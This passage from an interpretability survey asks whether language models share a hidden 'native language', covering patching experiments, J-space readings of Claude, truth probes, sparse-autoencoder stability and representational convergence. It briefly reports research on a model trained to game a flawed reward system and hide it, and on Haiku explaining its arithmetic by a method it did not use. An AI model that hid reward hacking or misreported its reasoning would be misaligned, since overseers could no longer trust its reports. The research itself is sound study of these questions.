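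The evidence that models use these directions is much weaker. With $B$ for a matrix that has the ten directions as its rows, the researchers replaced only that part of a state with the corresponding part from another form of the same text:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + B^\top B\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}).$$

They then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, which was 90 to 96 percent for the ten directions and 44 to 56 percent for the whole state. The paper describes the ten directions as "causally sufficient" for reasoning across forms. But replacing ten random directions left about 99 percent of the tokens unchanged, so a high score may mean only that the patch had little effect. The source also had the same meaning as the target. A patch from a different pattern would be more informative, because the model should then continue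 as if it had read that pattern.

Another problem is that all five averages reported for the ten directions lie above the upper end of their own 95 percent confidence intervals. For Mistral-7B, the average is 0.955 and the interval is 0.91 to 0.94. When the researchers deleted directions instead of replacing them, five directions for form affected the predictions more than the ten for reasoning, by a factor of 14 to 21 in every model except GPT-2 XL.

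Patching whole states from English prose into mathematics preserved 65 to 73 percent of the top tokens, but patching into code preserved only 16 to 22 percent. Yuan and Su attribute this to a difference between stating facts and giving a procedure. That doesn't explain why patching from English into Chinese prose also preserved fewer tokens than patching into mathematics, at 27 to 50 percent. The texts may also differ in content. The English example concludes that the ground is wet, whereas the Python version defines a function but never applies it.

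### Reactions before the assistant's turn

Base models can't show what post-training does to the states. Anthropic compared a Claude model with its own base model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using the J-space, the small part of the hidden state that corresponds to words the model is ready to produce. In one prompt, a user mentions taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and adds that all the pain "is gone". The researchers applied the Jacobian lens at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything:

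| Dose | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | pain, now, feels | safely, safe, maximum |
| 8,000 mg | pain, now, feels | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

In nine prompts about practical matters, the user mentioned a bereavement in passing. Both models produced sympathetic replies, and "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in the J-space during those replies. While the models were processing the user's message, such words ranked higher in the post-trained model, at or near the top, than in the base model. This may be because a post-trained model no longer has to predict what the user will write next, so it can use those positions to prepare the reply.

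The assistant's habits also left traces in the model's own turns:

- *Role-play.* When a prompt asked the model to play one of 40 characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of its turn. They didn't when it appeared as Claude, or in the base model.
- *Unwanted choices.* When researchers made the reply begin with an option that the model normally rejects, "BUT" became prominent in the J-space. In 88 percent of cases the model still went on to argue for that option.
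- *Forbidden thoughts.* The model had to copy a sentence without thinking of, say, the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge appeared in the J-space anyway, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent of trials, against 17 percent for the base model.

Gurnee and colleagues call their reading of the last result speculative, since the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to a failure to follow it. The lens also calls for some caution because it detects words that a model tends to produce, and post-training changes those tendencies. The base model may well distinguish a safe dose from an overdose in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

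Trained habits can appear where they have nothing to do with the content. Researchers had earlier trained a model to seek high scores from a flawed scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. Its J-space contained "reward" and "bias" at the start of replies to all kinds of questions, including neutral ones such as arithmetic. A full description of the model's state during a multiplication would therefore have to include an aim unrelated to multiplication.

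Meaning and habit may still be separable. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work. Its behaviour improved even without the interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those words largely undid the improvement, so at least some habits occupy parts of the model's state that researchers can delete. The equivalent test for the Tylenol prompt would be to delete the safety words and ask the model how much the user took. If it still gave the right dose, that would show it had kept the fact without the reaction.

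### "Can't answer" as the default

The diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku show in more detail how one of the assistant's habits works, that of saying when it doesn't know something. When Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", though no known athlete has that name. When they asked the assistant which sport he plays, Haiku apologized and said it had no record of him.

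The apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any dialogue between a human and an assistant activate this group, so declining is the default. For a well-known name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin to test this, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. In this case the habit of declining is separate from knowledge of the fact, because switching off the habit doesn't supply the missing fact.

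The same mechanism can fail when Haiku recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. "Known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognized his name, and strongly suppressing them eventually made Haiku refuse to answer. However, activating the features for unknown names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many edits had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity to have an effect, so the diagram is incomplete.

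Researchers studying how Haiku refuses harmful requests suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining and that post-training connects them to one general response. Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but not for using both together, which produces a toxic gas. Its features for particular dangers are active mostly in ordinary text, and they feed into general "harmful request" features that are active mostly in conversations with an assistant. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features.

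The scarcity of refusal features is weak support for this, because web text contains few refusals by an assistant, and a dictionary trained on it could miss refusal features even if the model had them. To see what post-training adds, researchers could train one dictionary on conversations with both the base and the post-trained model and check which features are active only in the post-trained model.

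### The assistant as a direction

If the assistant's manner is one ingredient of the state, it might correspond to a single direction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) estimates one by having models answer the same questions as their usual selves and in many other roles. The researchers average the states for each and subtract:

$$v_{\text{assistant}} = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}.$$

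They also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without specifying which role was the assistant. In three models, this direction and the one separating the assistant from other characters had a cosine similarity above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. So that separation is close to the largest difference among the roles. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant's end, and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" towards the other.

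Those traits combine tone with attitude to the truth, so subtracting the direction would probably change more than style. Tests of which features control the direction can also mislead. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds and subtracts each feature in 40 prompts and measures how far the state moves along an assistant axis in later layers. A feature that already points along the axis would move the state even if the model did nothing with it, so the researchers estimate this passive shift from random features.

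Instruction-following may have its own directions in a model's states. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Stolfo and co-authors that improves instruction-following by adding vectors to those states. The experiments by Lampinen, Li and colleagues show how easily researchers can mistake such a direction for one that represents content.

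### When "factual" changes sides

Lampinen and colleagues looked for a direction for factual truth in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with both possible answers. A probe learned to tell the factual answer from the false one by the state at the word "yes" or "no". With $\phi$ for the probe's score, $a_i^+$ for the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ for the false one, they calculated

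$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

If the probe scores the factual answer 3 and the false answer −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3, and the probe classifies the false answer as the factual one.

This reversal happened after a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Both probes may have detected the answer expected in the situation, which is usually the true or ethical one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to identify the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

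Even this probe reversed during longer conversations. The researchers replayed a dialogue about whether the model is conscious and another in which it praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's scores stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions on the conversation's topic. The model's answers also changed. In the second dialogue, accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 percent to 0, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

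When a dialogue had the model argue both for and against its own consciousness, the scores rose and fell depending on which side it was taking. A science-fiction story about a conscious model changed them much less. The researchers think this fits role-play better than a lasting change of belief. If so, the direction may represent something like "true according to the character who is speaking".

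If so, the model still encodes the content in the same way, and researchers have mislabelled the direction. But the experiment can't rule out that the model changes how it represents truth as the conversation goes on. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Researchers also applied the probe after the answer had appeared, so the scores don't show what caused the answer. In a separate steering test, however, the same change to a state could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Anyone compiling a dictionary of a hidden language would need to check its entries late in a conversation as well as at the start.

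### A request for the model's "native language"

A model asked to write in its "native language" instead of a human one might reply with invented symbols, rows of numbers or English phrases about vectors. It produces this reply like any other text, one token at a time, after training on stories about how machines talk and on examples of how an assistant should treat unusual requests. Even if the symbols recurred and seemed to follow rules, the reply would not necessarily be a direct view of a hidden language.

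Haiku's account of its own arithmetic shows why such a reply is weak evidence. Anthropic's researchers asked it for 36 + 59 and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, Haiku described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Their diagram of the calculation, which they drew with the method of *Circuit Tracing*, instead contains two parallel paths:

1. One path works with rough sizes. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
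2. The other path works with last digits. It combines a 6 and a 9 and arrives at a number ending in 5.
3. Together they point to 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

The researchers found the same features when they traced the question in its conversational form, so the mismatch doesn't come from comparing two different prompts. Haiku learned to add because this helped it predict text containing sums, and it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. That training didn't require its explanation to match its method.

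This is one example from one model, and self-reports aren't always wrong, since swapping concepts in the J-space often changed what Claude reported. But a model's report can depend on one part of its internal state while its behavior depends on another. Claude, for example, called a Spanish passage French and went on writing in Spanish. A model asked for its native language might likewise name something that has little to do with how it processes text.

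The language of a model's written reasoning is no better guide to its native language, because a short opening phrase can change it. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, made Qwen3-8B reason in any of 15 languages by starting its reasoning with a short phrase in that language. The average states for the different languages were separate at every layer they plotted, including the middle ones. That is compatible with shared concepts, because the model was processing different words each time. With all final answers in English, the share of distinct answers to open-ended questions rose from 28.6 percent after English reasoning to an average of 36.0 percent after reasoning in other languages. This may be because reasoning in a less familiar language is less predictable.

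Researchers could test a "native" text by asking a copy of the model that hasn't seen the original conversation to translate it. An accurate translation would show that the text contains information. But the two copies have the same training and might share a convention for invented languages, so the researchers should also request a text in the language of a fictional alien. If the second copy translates the alien text just as accurately, there is no reason to think that the "native" one is closer to the hidden states. Changing a concept inside the model and finding a matching change in the symbols wouldn't show that the text is closer either, because the model's English would change in the same way.

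## Whether there is one correct decomposition

Many of the experiments so far count, compare or edit features, which assumes that the hidden states divide into those features and not into others. If the model had a hidden language, that division would be a fact about the model and would not depend on which dictionary a researcher trained.

### Three conditions

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it meets three conditions:

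- *Complete.* The units cover everything the model represents. A dictionary without an entry for "make sure" fails if the model has a unit for that phrase.
- *Atomic.* No unit divides into smaller ones. An entry for "blue square" fails if the model has one unit for blue and another for square.
- *Unique.* No other set of units does the job equally well.

Existing dictionaries look incomplete, since no small set of SAE features could reproduce the signal that makes Gemma write English. But nobody has the true list of a model's units to check a dictionary against, so researchers test dictionaries indirectly. They check whether a larger dictionary finds more features, whether its entries can be broken down further, and whether a second training run produces the same entries.

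### Two dictionaries for the same states

A small example shows how uniqueness can fail. Take a model whose hidden states have only two numbers, and two dictionaries with two features each:

$$a_1 = (1,0),\quad a_2 = (0,1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_1 = (0.6,\,0.8),\quad b_2 = (0.8,\,-0.6).$$

All four features have length 1, and amounts may be negative. Both dictionaries rebuild these four states exactly:

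| Hidden state | With the $a$ features | With the $b$ features |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | $5a_1$ | $3b_1 + 4b_2$ |
| (0, 5) | $5a_2$ | $4b_1 - 3b_2$ |
| (3, 4) | $3a_1 + 4a_2$ | $5b_1$ |
| (4, −3) | $4a_1 - 3a_2$ | $5b_2$ |

Each dictionary needs six active features for the four states, and in each the amounts add up to 24, ignoring minus signs. An SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and small amounts, so it scores the two dictionaries equally.

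More data can break the tie. The state (10, 0) has a sparsity penalty of 10 with the $a$ features and 6 + 8 = 14 with the $b$ features, so if the model often produces states like that one, sparsity favors the $a$ dictionary. Sparsity is therefore evidence about the parts only if the data contain combinations that distinguish the two dictionaries.

### The same behaviour in different coordinates

A second kind of freedom comes from the model itself. Suppose a layer writes the state $h = (3,2)$ and the next layer reads it with the weights $w = (2,1)$, which gives a score of $2\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 2 = 8$. We now change the first layer so that it writes $Mh$ instead, and change the next layer's weights to $wM^{-1}$ to undo this:

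$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Mh = (5,2), \qquad wM^{-1} = (2,-1), \qquad 2\cdot 5 - 1\cdot 2 = 8.$$

The score is the same for every input, because $(wM^{-1})(Mh) = wh$. No test of the model's behaviour could detect the change.

The change preserves some descriptions of the state but not others. The old state was 3 times (1, 0) plus 2 times (0, 1). The matrix $M$ leaves the first feature where it is and moves the second to (1, 1), so the new state is 3 times (1, 0) plus 2 times (1, 1). The amounts are the same, but the angle between the features has shrunk from 90 to 45 degrees. An SAE trained on the new states might also learn a different dictionary, since its training error is based on distances, and $M$ changes distances.

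### Larger dictionaries and divisible features

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Because an SAE's output is a sum, they could move a feature from one SAE into another:

1. Take one feature from the larger SAE and add it to the smaller one.
2. Check whether the smaller SAE now rebuilds the hidden states better or worse.
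3. If it does better, the feature is *novel*, meaning that it supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If it does worse, the SAE now counts the same information twice, and the new feature should replace similar ones instead.

Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768 features. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On texts with that phrase, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, about twice the larger SAE's rise of 0.293. Novel features also appeared at each further doubling, up to 12,288 features. This is good evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. It can't show that SAEs of every size are, but nothing in this range suggests a size at which novel features stop appearing.

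Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. The training objective rewards having fewer active features, so it favours the nine combinations even if the model itself represents only the six separate colours and shapes.

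To see whether large dictionaries do contain such combinations, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE that takes the features of another SAE as its data. It rebuilt 49,152 features from 2,304 smaller parts, about four for each feature. The feature for Albert Einstein came apart into these:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

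A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled features that a small SAE learns directly from GPT-2's states, so they are probably not just a product of the second SAE.

Even so, the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the features, and a meta-SAE would return some sum of parts for any feature. GPT-2 may still use its Einstein direction as one unit. To find out, researchers would have to change each part on its own inside GPT-2 and see whether the model treats them separately.

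Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, avoid the problem by calling a unit atomic if the chosen explanation doesn't divide it further. This makes the condition easier to meet, but the person explaining then decides what the units are, whereas the words of a hidden language would have to be units the model itself uses. Zhang and Wang also evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activity were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant. These features matter most in a diagram of a model's computation.

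### The same training with a different seed

A more direct test of uniqueness is to train two SAEs that differ only in their seed, the setting that determines the random numbers an SAE starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, training both SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same data in the same order.

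They first paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, because an SAE's features have no fixed order. They chose the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared if it and its counterpart had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) in both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

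In an SAE with 32,768 features, 42 percent were shared across training seeds. In an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger SAEs had less of it.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had accurate labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model has a unit corresponding to the feature.

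Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and used a looser matching rule to measure how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About half the features were stable, returning in at least 95 percent of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, returning in at most 5 percent.

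Unstable features were active less often than stable ones and responded more to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Deleting them affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting stable features did, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to make up for their lower activity. When the researchers repeated the training on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, so the stability must reflect something GPT-2 learned.

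The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of the space of hidden states in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial example with 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs recovered them almost every time. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and SAEs recovered them only about a quarter of the time. This resembles the choice between the $a$ and $b$ features, which describe the same plane but divide it differently.

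Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but Lim and Dasari (2026) report in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that stable features can be predicted from a single run. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur in other runs. Some of this effect may come from how features are matched, since a feature in a crowded region has more potential matches in another dictionary.

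### When a dictionary is unique

Theory can specify when two runs must agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem from an older field called dictionary learning. It requires that no two different lists of amounts, each with at most $k$ active features, produce the same hidden state. With $D$ for the dictionary and $z$ and $z'$ for two such lists,

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z'.$$

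If two dictionaries both meet this condition and both rebuild a suitable set of

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

states exactly, where $d$ is the number of features, they must be the same dictionary apart from the order and scale of the features.

This would be the uniqueness that a hidden language requires, but the guarantee is hard to apply. For the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, with $d = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, $n$ has more than 360 digits. Far fewer states might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Real SAEs also never rebuild their states exactly.

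Song and colleagues argue that SAEs can come close anyway, especially the TopK type, which keeps only the $k$ most active features. On language-model states, paired features from two TopK runs had an average similarity of 0.80. This is compatible with the 42 percent from Paulo and Belrose, which is a share of features rather than an average similarity. If half the pairs matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would count as shared.

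Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than the standard type, but Song and colleagues found the opposite in their settings. A difference in how many features never activate may partly explain the disagreement.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough. Put $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ into one dictionary and consider the state (4, 2):

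$$4a_1 + 2a_2 = (4,2) = 4b_1 + 2b_2.$$

Two SAEs could have exactly these four features and still activate different ones on the same text. Nelson and colleagues therefore call an SAE identifiable only if separate training runs yield nearly the same features and nearly the same amount of each, apart from order and sign.

They prove that this holds approximately under four conditions. The SAE must rebuild the states accurately, the data must cover them densely, features must occur in varied combinations, and features that occur together must point in sufficiently different directions. The last condition requires that

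$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for some small $\delta$, whenever the active features in $z$ come from two lists of amounts that the SAE actually uses. In the example, subtracting one list for (4, 2) from the other gives the amounts 4, 2, −4 and −2. Their squares add up to 40, but the resulting state is zero, so the condition fails for every $\delta$ below 1.

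The researchers changed the SAE to bring it closer to these conditions. The table shows the average similarity of paired features, then the overlap of active features on the same input.

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61; 0.11 | 0.81; 0.40 |
| With negative amounts allowed | 0.94; 0.49 | 0.87; 0.63 |
| With all changes | 1.00; 1.00 | 0.80; 0.38 |

On artificial data made from a known dictionary, the full method was almost perfectly stable. On Pythia it rebuilt the states best but was slightly less stable than the ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Another possibility is that Pythia's states are not sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case there would be no true dictionary to recover.

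### What the training objective adds

Odd behaviour in a dictionary can come from the model or from the SAE. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) separates the two by deriving conditions that any best-scoring dictionary must satisfy, whatever model it describes.

For example, a model might represent both "dog" and "labrador". Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two features, and let $s$ be the activity of "labrador" minus its average, scaled so that its lowest value is −1. Dorrell's condition for two features then requires that $-\cos\theta$ lie within the range of values that $s$ takes while "dog" is inactive. But every labrador is a dog, so whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, and $s$ is always −1. That leaves only

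$$-\cos\theta = -1, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = 0.$$

The two features would have to point in the same direction, which would make them one feature. A best-scoring dictionary therefore can't contain a general feature and a special case of it side by side. Researchers had already noticed two ways in which SAEs avoid this:

- *Splitting.* The general feature disappears, and the dictionary has only features for the particular breeds.
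- *Absorption.* The general feature remains but has gaps. For instance, a feature for words that start with S stays inactive on "short", which has a feature of its own.

The absence of a general "dog" feature is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the concept. Dorrell similarly explains why some dictionaries contain pairs of features that point in opposite directions. When amounts can't be negative, a quantity that is active more than half the time needs one feature for each direction.

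The theory also explains why features keep dividing as dictionaries grow. In the two-number example, a dictionary with all four features needs only one of them for each of the four original states, and the amounts add up to 20 instead of 24. In general, if a dictionary can be any size, one of the best-scoring solutions has a separate feature for every data point. The objective therefore doesn't favour the true number of units, even if there is one. This supports Leask and colleagues' conclusion that dictionary size is the researcher's choice.

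A dictionary also depends on its training data. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2's states for English web text. Among 3,700 features, no pair broke the condition on that text or on English Wikipedia, but some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One feature was active on French loan words in English. On French Wikipedia, it was active almost everywhere, including whenever a grammatical feature for words like "as" was active. The two features were then related in the same way as "dog" and "labrador", and a dictionary trained on French would not have kept both.

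This is another reason to be cautious about the shared grammar features that Brinkmann and colleagues found, since their dictionary came mostly from English text. However, a dictionary can satisfy Dorrell's conditions and still be wrong. The conditions also describe an idealized SAE, and he checked them only for pairs and small sets of features.

### Which changes count as no change

Whether a decomposition is unique depends on when two decompositions count as the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that many claims about representations don't specify this. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions or other linear structures. Yao, Li and Liu consider it incomplete until researchers specify which transformations of the hidden states make no difference.

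| Transformations that make no difference | Descriptions that stay true |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | How many dimensions a set of features spans |
| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling | Angles and cosine similarities |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths, distances and an SAE's reconstruction error |

The matrix $M$ from the earlier example belongs in the first row, so it preserves the number of dimensions but not the angles. If $M$ counts as making no difference, then whether two concepts are at right angles can't be a fact about what the model does.

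Researchers can't choose the transformations freely, because the model's design already allows some of them. In attention, for example, how much one position draws on another depends on the product of a query vector and a key vector. In ordinary attention, any invertible transformation of the queries leaves every result the same if the keys are transformed to match. The angles between keys can therefore change without changing what the model computes. This transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't count against comparing angles there, as most of the SAE studies do.

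The features of an SAE can also be mixed with each other, but sparsity helps limit the choices. Mixing the features generally changes the penalty on their total activity, unless it only reorders them or flips their signs. But two dictionaries can still have the same penalty on particular data, as the four states showed. The same problem arises with the Jacobian lens, which has a direction for every token and therefore many more directions than the hidden state has numbers.

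Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in those weights are facts about a real model even if other weights might produce the same behavior. They accept this but reply that the angles are then facts about only that training run. A broader claim requires showing that the angles recur when the model is trained again.

### Useful maps and canonical languages

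Defenders of a hidden language can reply that the instability is a fault of current SAEs and that better methods will recover stable features. Some evidence supports this. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the most stable features found in several runs, and these reconstructed the hidden states nearly as well as before. The standard type of SAE was even more stable, with 81 percent of features stable and almost none unstable, but it captured 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features.

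More training alone may not eliminate unstable features. In the main experiment, their share levelled off at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion tokens of training data. Runs can also agree because they share a starting point. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examined the archetypal SAE, a method whose runs had agreed unusually well. Those runs had all started from the same dictionary. When given different random starts, archetypal SAEs converged more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs.

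Better methods could still show that there is a canonical language, but only if the features they find don't depend on dictionary size. If a method always returns the same 16,000 features, but always returns a different set of 32,000 when researchers ask for more, it is stable but doesn't show which set contains the model's units. Researchers would need features that recur across seeds, dictionary sizes and types of SAE, that leave out nothing important, and that act as units in the model when someone edits them.

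Another reply is that a decomposition only needs to be unique up to order and sign. This is right, because reordering a dictionary's entries doesn't change the dictionary, and a negative amount of a "hot" feature can represent "cold". If a model's features were otherwise unique, the model would still have a canonical language. But order and sign don't account for the differences researchers have found between training runs with different random seeds, where features are missing or divide a region differently.

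A looser version of this reply treats whole regions as the units. Yao and colleagues cite work in which a model represents the days of the week as a circle. A circle lies in a plane, and many pairs of directions describe that plane equally well, so the plane could be a canonical unit even if no direction in it is. But the region shared by GPT-2's unstable features is far larger than a plane, with an effective number of dimensions about 60 percent of the number in a hidden state. We therefore learn little about the individual concepts in it by finding the same region in every run.

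The most modest reply is that a decomposition can be useful without being unique. Moving from (5, 0) to (4, −3) means subtracting $a_1 + 3a_2$ in one of the small dictionaries, and subtracting $3b_1$ and adding $b_2$ in the other. With the next layer's weights at (2, 1), both descriptions correctly predict that the score falls from 10 to 5. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia also detected known concepts about equally well, with accuracies of 0.906 to 0.909, although their stability differed. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition".

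This reply supports treating a dictionary as a useful tool but not as a canonical language, since it leaves open that another dictionary might work just as well. However, edits could also help to choose between dictionaries that reconstruct the model's states equally well. Deleting $a_1$ from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), whereas deleting $b_1$ leaves nothing. If one deletion removed a single property from the model's answer and the other disturbed several, that difference would be evidence for one dictionary over the other.

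## Whether different models converge on the same representation

Even a unique decomposition of GPT-2 would describe only GPT-2. For language models to share a single hidden language, it would have to appear in other models too, even though they start from different random numbers, learn from different text, and vary in size and design.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that different models converge on similar representations. It proposes that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when their data and training objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows, and the models gradually recover the world that casts them.

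### One world, many models

A photograph of a street and a sentence describing it come from the same street, so a model trained on photographs and one trained on sentences should both do better if they represent what was on the street. Huh and colleagues add two reasons why more capable models should have more similar representations. Fewer representations work for a model that has to solve many tasks, because each task rules some out. And if there is a best representation, two large networks are more likely to reach it, while two small ones may reach different approximations.

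The argument allows for models converging on more than one representation, since narrowing the set of good representations may still leave several. Models trained on different kinds of sensory data may also never match completely because, as Huh and colleagues note, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models, which turn images into vectors. The models that solved more visual tasks arranged their vectors for a set of photographs more similarly than weaker models did. A second experiment used Wikipedia images and their captions, giving the images to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the images.

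### Neighbours and distances

Researchers compare two models by looking at how each arranges the same inputs. They can't compare the models' vectors number by number, because the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions and their axes have no common meaning. The results depend heavily on which aspect of the arrangement the researchers score.

Huh and colleagues used *nearest-neighbour agreement*. For each of $n$ inputs, one lists the $k$ inputs whose vectors are closest to it in model $A$ and in model $B$, and calculates what share of the two lists is the same:

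$$s_{\text{neighbours}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead depends on the distances between all the inputs. With one row per input in the matrices $X$ and $Y$, and the mean of each column subtracted,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating one model's vectors or making them all longer by the same factor doesn't change the score.

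Suppose that two models represent each of five words by a single number:

| | cat | dog | car | bus | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Model B | 11 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

In both models, "cat" and "dog" are each other's nearest neighbours, as are "car" and "bus", and the word nearest to "rain" is "bus". With $k=1$, the neighbour score is therefore 1. But "cat" is 3 away from "car" in model A and 11 away in model B. For CKA, we subtract each model's mean, which gives (−4, −3, −1, 0, 8) and (6, 4, −5, −4, −1). With one number per word, the formula reduces to

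$$\text{CKA}=\frac{(-24-12+5+0-8)^2}{90\cdot 94}=\frac{1521}{8460}\approx 0.18.$$

Huh and colleagues reported a trend towards models agreeing on which inputs are close neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that the same study found only "a very weak trend" with CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. A fully shared model of reality would require the models to agree on distances too.

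### How size alone raises the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two models can look more alike just because they are larger.

One cause is *width*, the number of entries in a vector. Take two sets of random vectors with nothing in common. Any entry of one set will still correlate slightly with any entry of the other by accident, and wider models have more such pairs. If the entries are independent and have variance 1, the squared accidental correlations add up on average to

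$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the two widths. After CKA's own scaling, the chance level grows roughly with width divided by the number of inputs. For the neighbour score, it is $k/(n-1)$ at any width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores produced by chance will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

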